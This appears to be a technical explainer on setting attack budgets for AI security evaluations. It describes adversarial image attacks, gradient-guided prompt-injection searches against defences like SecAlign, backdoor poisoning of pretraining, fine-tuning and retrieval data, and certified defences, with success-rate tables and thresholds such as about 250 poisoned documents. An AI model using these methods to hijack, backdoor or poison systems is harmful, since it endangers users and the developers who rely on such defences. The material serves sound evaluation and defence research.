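*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies ε and the number of steps separately. Its method, FRA-Attack, alters a picture so that a model describes it as a different, chosen picture. Because the target models were closed, the researchers searched for the alterations on three open surrogates, which were image encoders that turn pictures into numerical descriptions. The table gives average success rates for 100 pairs of pictures on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

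| ε, with 300 steps | Success rate | Steps, with ε = 16/255 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 50 | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 300 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 500 | 62.3% |

A larger ε permits larger changes to an image, while more steps search the same set of images more thoroughly. An attacker with 300 steps and an ε of 8/255 does about as well as one with 50 steps and an ε of 16/255. But the second attacker can double their success rate by running the search for longer, while the first may need a larger ε.

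A step takes the same computation whatever ε is, so the rise from 60% to 80% took the attacker no extra computation. The scenario determines how large ε can be. Yuan and colleagues consider 32/255 far above the level of change that people usually miss. That matters if someone will look at the picture and expect it to seem normal, but a stranger who emails a picture to an assistant may not need to disguise it.

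An attacker might be able to exceed 62% with an ε of 16/255, even though the success rate levels off after 300 steps. When Yuan and colleagues removed momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, the success rate at 300 steps fell from 60% to 38%. In their larger test of 1,000 pairs, four recent attack methods with the same ε and number of steps had success rates from 23.4% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4.

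The definition of success also made a large difference. The judge, GPT-4o, scored how similar the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture were. Lowering the threshold for success from 0.5 to 0.3 raised FRA-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 75.4%.

This search required no access to the targets. Each altered picture took about 43 seconds of GPU time on the surrogates, and the attacker then needed only one response from the target. A budget measured in target calls would therefore be the same for 50 search steps as for 500.

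### When the gradient misleads

A gradient search can fail because the system is robust or because the gradient points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients "obfuscated" when a defence's own design makes them useless to an attacker. They found three ways in which this happens, and a way for testers to get around each:

- **A step with no useful gradient.** Rounding pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The testers ran the real defence on each image but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.
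- **Randomness.** If the defence changes each image at random, a gradient from one random draw may not suit the next. The testers averaged over many draws.
- **A very long chain of calculations.** The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control along the way. The testers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables that avoided the chain.

Researchers presented nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that they claimed could resist white-box attacks, but they offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The stronger of the other two used a model trained on attacked images, and it still labelled 47% of images correctly at an ε of about 8/255. Its designers had already run all the checks for misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

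Most of those checks are the consistency checks between tiers described earlier. Another is to test random points within ε. If one of 100,000 such points fools the classifier and the gradient search found none that did, the search isn't working properly. Passing every check doesn't guarantee that the search works, since the list may not cover every kind of misleading gradient.

The altered images can also show whether the gradient carries real information. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, trying to make them call a football a cube. The successful attack on a model with no training against attacks looked like noise and left the ball round, but on a model with extensive training of this kind, the search succeeded only by making the ball look more like a cube. The second model's gradient had evidently led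 the search to something the model used to judge shape.

### Why text needs a discrete search

An attack on text has to choose among separate tokens, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a 25-token passage has 100,000²⁵, or 10¹²⁵, possible versions. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but replacing one token with another is a large change, so the prediction is often wrong.

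Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for testing. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran it on prompt injections with 20 changeable tokens. At each step, the gradient suggested 256 replacements for each position, or 5,120 in all. The search tested 512 of these and kept the best. Over 500 steps, that makes 500 gradient calculations and 256,000 tests of candidate texts, so the tests account for nearly all of the computation.

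GCG's gradient-based shortlist may not help much. Pandya and colleagues compared GCG with a version that picked candidates at random, using the same starting texts and the same number of tests. On average over 50 examples, neither version did noticeably better. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also found no advantage from gradients on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, where the success rate was about 33% with random candidates and about 25% with gradient-guided ones.

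Access to the weights helps even an attacker who ignores the gradient. In both experiments, the random version of the attack could calculate exactly how likely each candidate was to produce the desired output, which an attacker can't do from the model's answers alone.

Gradients may also be more useful against other kinds of language model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* measured how many edits an attacker needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top of a set of search results. Gradient-guided swaps took 16 edits on average, swaps suggested by a language model took 34, and crude changes such as misspellings took 63. But against models that score the quality of chatbot answers, gradient-guided swaps took 94 edits and swaps suggested by a language model took 49.

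### How small attack budgets make defences look stronger

In the same study's comparison of a small and a large search, described earlier, training a search model on crude edits cut the small search's attack success rate from 72% to 9%, but the large search's rate only fell from nearly 100% to 78%. Neither attack used gradients, so the problem isn't specific to gradient-based attacks.

McDonald and colleagues found a similar effect in a gradient attack on images. They added text to a picture and tried to make the model repeat it, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the picture. They tracked the attacker's loss, which is higher when the desired output is less likely. For a model with moderate training against attacks, the instruction seemed to help after 100 steps, raising the loss from 7.5 to 9.3. After 300 steps, the benefit had almost disappeared, with a loss of 7.0 without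 the instruction and 7.2 with it. For the most robust model, the benefit lasted, with a loss of 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. Each figure averages only two runs, but the example shows why it helps to record the loss, since most of these attacks never succeeded and success rates alone would have hidden most of the differences.

Text attacks have a size limit as well as a search budget. Pandya and colleagues varied how many tokens the attacker could add around a fixed instruction. They attacked two models defended by SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer its user's instructions to any in the data. An attack succeeded if the model's output began with "Hacked". The table compares GCG with the team's own method, ASTRA, which first looks for text that draws the model's attention to the injected instruction and then continues with GCG.

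| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's designers had tested it with 20 tokens and reported a GCG success rate near zero. Five more tokens nearly tripled ASTRA's success rate on the Llama model, but the first 20 tokens all came after the instruction and the extra five came before it. The new position probably contributed to the increase, and the extra length may not be the main reason for it. With the total fixed at 30 tokens, Hofer and colleagues found a success rate of about 14% when the tokens were on both sides of the instruction, compared with 8% or 3% when they were all on one side. Each rate is based on only 40 examples, so one success changes a rate by 2.5 percentage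 points.

Pandya and colleagues argue that the number of tokens has no natural limit like ε, because models can read very long documents and nobody may notice a few extra lines in a web page. They recommend testing a defence at several token counts and measuring how fast the attack success rate rises. A defence that holds at 20 tokens and fails at 25 gives little protection, since an attacker can easily add five more.

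### Can defences keep up with attackers?

Defenders can use more computation too, usually by training the model on attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2024) measured the effects of both attackers' and defenders' computation on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly in classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attack success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, whether or not the model had been trained on attacks, and there was no budget beyond which the trained models became safe.

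Training on attacks did help a great deal. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. The relationship was roughly

attack computation ∝ (training computation)ˢ

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. An attacker who also doubled their spending would therefore do better than before.

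As models grew, attackers needed more resources relative to defenders. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. Without this training, however, larger models were sometimes easier to attack than smaller ones.

The comparison of growth rates also leaves out that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments ran a new search for every input.

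The results apply only to attacks similar to those used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against hostile text at the end of a prompt. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the text was moved to 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning. The models are also small by today's standards, and few of the tests required them to generate text, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots.

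### Strong defence or weak attack?

A low white-box success rate may reflect a poor search rather than the limits of white-box access, as with the jailbreak results earlier. Hofer and colleagues compared the gradient-based attack GCG with TAP, in which an attacker model writes injections in ordinary language and revises them based on the target's responses. On 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B and GCG about 24%. TAP was also faster, at 0.6 hours per search compared with 1.5, although this excludes most of the computation used by GPT-5, which wrote the injections.

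One likely reason for GCG's low rate is its objective. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out an action with the right details, but GCG searched for text that would make the agent *say* it would. Targeting the exact command worked even less well, because commands are long and a single wrong character can spoil them. Pandya and colleagues' results also suggest that the objective matters. With 20 tokens and 500 steps, changing the search's initial objective raised the success rate on the Mistral model from 32.5% to 75%.

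Combining attacks can reveal still more failures. StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind as SecAlign, resisted GCG on 12 of 40 examples when protecting Mistral. ASTRA succeeded on 10 of those 12, bringing the combined success rate to 95%.

A thorough search takes a lot of computation on a large model. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, raised the attacker's computation fiftyfold when it moved from a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time to one that uses 70 billion. Even so, limits on computation restricted the larger model's test to 20 examples. The attack succeeded on 12 of them without a defence, six with Meta-SecAlign and seven with the new defence. Both defences seem to help, but a difference of one example can't show which is better. On the smaller model, a weaker version of the attack ranked the two systems used for comparison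 in a different order from the stronger version, so a weak search can mislead even a buyer who only wants to know which of two systems is safer.

### Attackers without the weights

An attack found by gradient search on a surrogate model has to transfer to a closed model to work there. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. The table shows the results for attacks designed to work on many tasks.

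| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |

Hofer and colleagues ran gradient searches only on models with 4 billion parameters. The resulting attacks transferred fairly well to much larger models from the same family, but hardly at all to most others. These results show that GCG attacks transfer poorly to the leading models of 2025, but not how well GCG would work for someone with those models' weights. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded less than 5% of the time against it, a much lower rate than on the small model. But when the researchers ran four searches for each task pair, one version of TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs.

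Attacks on images transfer better, but unevenly. FRA-Attack's success rate on open models ranged from 28% for Gemma 3 27B to 87% for GLM-4.6V. Using one surrogate image encoder instead of three cut its average success rate on the three closed models in the earlier table from 60% to about 14%. A test report on transferred attacks should therefore name the surrogates, as well as giving ε and the number of steps.

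A company that tests its own model has the weights and doesn't need a surrogate. If it tests only transferred attacks, it learns how exposed the model is to outsiders today, but little about what would happen if the weights leaked.

### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer to a particular input. Unlike a failed search, it rules out every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented, no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

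Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof for an image classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can shift the proportions only slightly, so a label with a large enough majority has to stay in first place. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, then no change smaller than

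r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58.

This limit applies to the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ε in FRA-Attack instead limits the change to each number separately. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a picture by 16/255 gives a total change of about 24, some 42 times the certified 0.58. An attacker who changed every number equally would stay within the certificate only at an ε of about 0.4/255, which is less than one level of brightness. Robustness "within ε" may therefore mean very different things for two systems.

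Smoothing also has drawbacks. The system has to classify thousands of noisy copies to estimate p, which makes each answer slower, and because p is only an estimate, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

Certificates and attacks are most informative together, because certificates give a lower bound on the number of images that are safe within the perturbation limit and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 images correctly with a certificate, and the best attack fails on 55. The true number of safe images is then between 40 and 55. A better proof could raise the lower bound, and a better attack could reduce the upper one.

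A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its limit, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rotated picture. It also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that the label is correct. Someone who had poisoned the training data could make the classifier consistently give the wrong label, and the certificate would then guarantee that changes within the limit don't correct it.

Prompt injection is even harder to cover with a proof, because the attacker adds whole sentences instead of making small changes to existing ones. For example, a proof that an email assistant behaves the same when any three words of a message change would not apply when an attacker writes the entire message.

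## How is a data-poisoning budget defined and tested?

A data-poisoning budget is the number of examples or documents an attacker can plant before the attack takes effect. Poisoning needs its own budget because counting target calls leaves out nearly all of the attacker's effort. In the email example, the data poisoner may spend months planting 100 training examples but make no more target calls than the stranger who sends a single email.

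A poisoning tier needs two numbers, m for the planted examples and k for the later calls to the target model. The attacker plants the m examples once and can then use the backdoor against every copy of the trained model.

### What the attacker can poison

A budget of a hundred poisoned documents means something different for pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, so an attacker can post documents online and hope that the developer collects them. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of prompts and answers. The attacker needs a way into that set, perhaps as a contractor or as a user whose messages the provider trains on. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants a document in the store that the assistant consults, and the attack lasts only as long as the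 document stays there.

The attacker's goal determines what to measure. If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, an ordinary benchmark will show the damage. A backdoor is meant to leave benchmark scores unchanged, so testers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger.

### Measuring a backdoor

The success rate with the trigger can mislead on its own, because some models misbehave without any poisoning. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, measured how often models complied with harmful requests. The table shows the results for two of the models before and after poisoning with a one-word trigger.

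| Model | Unpoisoned, no trigger | Unpoisoned, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 15.8% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 89.8% |

The poisoning raised the Llama model's rate with the trigger by 75 percentage points and the Mistral model's by less than seven, because the Mistral model already complied with most harmful requests. From the last column alone, the attack appears to have worked equally well on both models. A test report needs all four figures to show how much of the misbehaviour comes from the poison and how much depends on the trigger.

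In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also tested phrases that resemble the trigger. People are more likely to discover a backdoor by accident if it responds to those phrases too.

Testers also need to check that the model has kept its abilities, by comparing it with a model given the same training without the poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50%, so the poison did not cause the drop. Both models had become worse at replying with just the letter of an answer, which the test required.

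### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so this assumption implies that poisoning them takes more poisoned data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published the largest test of this assumption up to that time.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

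The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The test compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250, when the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was no better protected than the smallest one, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

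The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in the team's other experiments. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in the same way, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. According to the curve they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

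In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples with a different backdoor, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. If the email assistant's model behaved the same way, the illustrative low budget of 10 poisoned examples would fall below the threshold and the medium budget of 100 would fall above it.

### Why percentages misstate the effort

The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models, and how many documents of the same length a 0.1% budget would allow.

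| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A tier that allows 0.1% gives an attacker of the larger model over 600 times as many documents as the attack needed. Success at that budget is weak evidence that someone who can place only a few hundred pages would succeed. A percentage can also make the tier too weak. If testers applied the 0.00016% that was enough for the large model to the small one, the attacker would get only 11 or 12 documents and would almost certainly fail. The testers might then conclude that the small model was more secure, although 250 documents were enough for both.

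The attacker must write documents and get them into the dataset, and doubling the dataset does not change that work. A percentage budget, however, would then let the attacker plant twice as many documents.

A percentage is a suitable budget for an attacker who controls part of a source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one public training dataset. A report should still give the number and length of the poisoned documents and the size of the dataset, so that readers can convert between percentages and document counts.

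### Complex behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the 72 models had only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In small tests, they trained the language-switching models further on examples that answered German questions in English. This removed most of the effect, reducing the success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

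A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both questions with a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, and then turned the models into agents in three further stages using clean data. The table shows the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

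| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of file path that may occur naturally | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker must insert | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

The 92.7% success rate is for m = 100 million poisoned tokens and k = 32 target calls, so it isn't comparable with a single-call rate. Hu and colleagues chose 32 calls because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

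The timing of the test also matters. The success rate was low right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format users give instructions in. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format, so someone who tested only the pretrained model could have declared it safe.

This attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, down to 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's 420,000. At that level, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. An attack that always worked with simple gibberish may therefore work only sometimes when the behaviour is complex and has to survive later training. But the two studies used different models and measures, so they don't show how much more poisoned data a more complex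 behaviour requires.

Later training can deactivate a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave a success rate above 90% with the trigger, but clean training on human preferences between answers then deactivated the backdoor. One possible reason the result differs from Hu and colleagues' is that this later training dealt directly with how the model responds to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the attacker had changed. The clean stages in Hu and colleagues' experiment included nothing in particular that would make the agent unlearn its response to the trigger.

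### Planting documents for retrieval

An assistant typically gives the model only the few stored documents most relevant to a question. An attacker has to get a planted document into that selection and then get the model to answer from it instead of the correct ones. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who knows neither the system's design nor the users' questions and who refines the document on surrogate models. The attacker tries to falsify one fact in the fact-level test, and many facts from a real document with a single planted one in the document-level test.

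On a collection of biomedical texts, with five documents retrieved per question, the results were:

| Planted documents | Success on fact-level targets | Success on document-level targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.34% | 46.77% |
| 5 | 90.20% | 53.90% |

The first document accounted for most of the effect, and four more added 12 and 7 percentage points. The extra documents were reworded versions of the same text, so five documents that appeared to come from independent sources might be more persuasive.

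These success rates cover only the trials in which the system retrieved planted material. With one planted document, that happened in 75.7% of fact-level trials and 40.2% of document-level trials. The overall success rates were therefore about 59% (0.757 × 0.7834) and 19%. Planting more documents should also raise the chance that the system retrieves at least one, so the overall benefit of a larger budget is probably greater than the table shows.

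The distinction changes the conclusion about one possible defence, retrieving more documents so that correct ones outnumber the planted one. The next table shows the fact-level results with one planted document. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Documents retrieved per question | Planted document retrieved | Success when retrieved | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
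| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

A longer list gives the planted document a better chance of being selected, which cancels out the defence's apparent benefit in the third column.

Increasing the number of documents in the store with the right answer from one to five reduced the attack's fact-level success rate from 78% to 63%. A retrieval budget therefore needs to specify both how many documents the attacker plants and how many correct ones are in the store.

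### When more poison means less success

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding more poison lowered an attack's success rate. In other results so far, the rate has stayed the same or risen as poison was added.

In their main experiment, the researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists, which contained no German, were the poison. Another copy, without the instruction, wrote similar lists for users with other names. They then fine-tuned the original model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions.

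After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training was not the cause. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of answers were in German.

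Another test kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The success rate was 0% with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 9,000 (30%) were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all 30,000 were.

Similar results appeared in three other settings:

| Behaviour | Poison alone | Poison mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Model adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Model gives misaligned (for example, harmful) answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
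| Image classifier misreads marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, the researchers replaced 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones, and the attack did better with the remaining fifth. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data shows the model what the trigger is for. If every list of numbers also mentions Michael, the model can't tell whether the hidden trait belongs to the task or to the name. Clean lists without the name point to the name. The researchers express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that reaches the student is

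L = 1 / (1 + C/m + C/(A + q·n))

Here m is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants A and C describe how hard the model is to change. With the researchers' illustrative values of A = 50 and C = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) makes no difference. Consistent with this, replacing the clean lists with general instructions cut the German answers to 0%.

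The formula doesn't cover every case. Gemma-3-4b-it did learn to answer in German from poison alone, given 50,000 or more examples. There is also a minimum, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even among 100,000 clean ones. All the language models were small, and the researchers didn't test pretraining.

These results don't contradict the near-constant count, because Souly and colleagues always mixed the poison with clean data. Their safety fine-tuning sets contained one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example with the trigger, so the sets already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

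The dominance rule for tiers still holds, because an attacker with 30,000 examples can choose to plant 9,000. But a test that always plants the full amount may miss the best attack. Testers should try several numbers of poisoned examples up to the limit, and mix them with the kind of clean data the developer uses. A safety check that examines a suspicious batch by itself, or trains a model on that batch alone, could find nothing wrong.

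### Filters and the training recipe

If a filter removes a share d of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs m in the final dataset has to submit about m/(1 − d). To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 90%, the attacker must submit about 2,500. The share removed depends on how the attacker writes the documents. When Chen, He and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a detector, it caught every document from two older attacks that produce garbled text but only 2.6% of those from the MIRAGE attack, which read like normal prose. A report should therefore specify whether the budget counts documents before or after filtering.

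The attacker also usually can't control or even know how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues tested different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model, using 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment with Gemma, switching to a simpler training algorithm stopped the attack completely. The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it depends on how the model is trained.

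An attacker can succeed without knowing the training recipe. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, its clean data or the later training stages, and still reached a 92.7% success rate. An attacker who knows the recipe, such as an employee, belongs in a separate tier.

### The cost of repeated training

Testers can get a budget curve for a query attack from one run by noting when each goal first succeeds, but a poisoning test normally requires training a new model for each value of m. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, both grew about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so training the largest once took about 470 times as much computation as training the smallest.

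Testing the trained model on more prompts can't replace additional training runs. A thousand prompts may show precisely how one poisoned model behaves, but they don't show whether the same number of poisoned documents would work if the developer trained again. If an attack works in three runs out of three, its true chance of working could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The case for 250 documents is stronger because the attack worked in all 24 runs across different model and dataset sizes. If those runs are treated as repeats of one experiment, the lower bound is about 88%.

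Evaluators can save computation by resuming from a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did in their language-switching experiments, or by measuring the backdoor at intervals during a single run. The second method gives an approximate curve because the model sees more poisoned documents as training continues. But the learning rate usually changes too, so the curve may not match one from separate runs.

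Retrieval poisoning takes much less compute to test because it requires no training. Chen, He and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each collection. In each trial, they planted a document, asked a question and then removed the document.

### Certificates against a stated number of examples

Certificates can cover poisoning as well as altered images, by guaranteeing that changing up to m training examples can't alter a particular output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends an existing certification method from classifiers to language models. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. One changed example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote per token.

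Suppose the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. Each vote that the attacker moves from one to the other narrows the gap by two, so the result is safe from m changes if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2m + 1

With 60 votes against 39, the gap is 21 and m is 10. Ten changed votes would leave the count at 50 to 49, and an eleventh would reverse it. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example lets the attacker choose a model's vote.

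Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker can't change any token of the output, while validity means only that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, such as a payment to the wrong account. Validity is often more useful for text, because many wordings are harmless. For agents that call tools, they certified validity against an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another test, validity held for more than 90% of outputs against nine changed examples.

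Nine examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that were enough to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. As with images, though, the certificate is only a lower bound. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, so the defence can help beyond what the certificate guarantees.

The main drawback is that every model has to run for every answer. Ghitu and Wicker reduced this computation by training only part of each model separately, but this weakened the guarantees. They also describe a similar defence for retrieval, in which the system answers from each document separately and then combines the answers, so that a few planted documents can't determine the result.

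## Why does the success rate rise with more attempts?

The success rate rises with more attempts partly because of chance. A language model usually chooses each piece of its output at random from a weighted list, so an attack that fails once may work when the attacker repeats it. How fast the rate rises depends on how the chance of success varies between goals, so two systems with the same success rate on the first attempt can have very different rates after a hundred.

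### One goal, many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker achieves the goal unless every attempt fails, so

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective. The researchers also sent Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, without any jailbreak. The model complied with none of them when it gave one response to each. When it gave 100 responses to each, a judge model found at least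 one harmful answer for 25 of the 50.

A test with one response per request can easily miss a weakness that tends to appear only over many attempts. If all 50 requests had the same chance p of success on each attempt, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would put p at about 0.7%. Testing each of the 50 requests once would then produce no successes about 70% of the time.

### Averaging over goals

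The attack success rate covers many goals, and each goal i has its own probability pᵢ. The expected rate is the average of the formula over all the goals:

ASR@k = average over goals of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The average has to come after the formula, because averaging the probabilities first gives a different answer. Consider two systems on which a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time:

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has p = 0.05 | 5% of goals always fall, the rest never do |
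|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

Repeated attempts let an attacker reach almost every goal on the first system but no additional goals on the second. These two cases are the extremes. For a given average p, the success rate grows fastest when all goals are equally hard, and any unevenness slows it down. A single-attempt rate of 5% can therefore lead to anything from 5% to 99.4% after 100 independent attempts, depending on how p is distributed over the goals.

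Real systems fall between the extremes. In CAISI's agent hijacking tests, described earlier, repeating the same attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, two attempts would have raised the rate above 80%. The actual increase was smaller because some tasks, such as the file theft, rarely succeeded.

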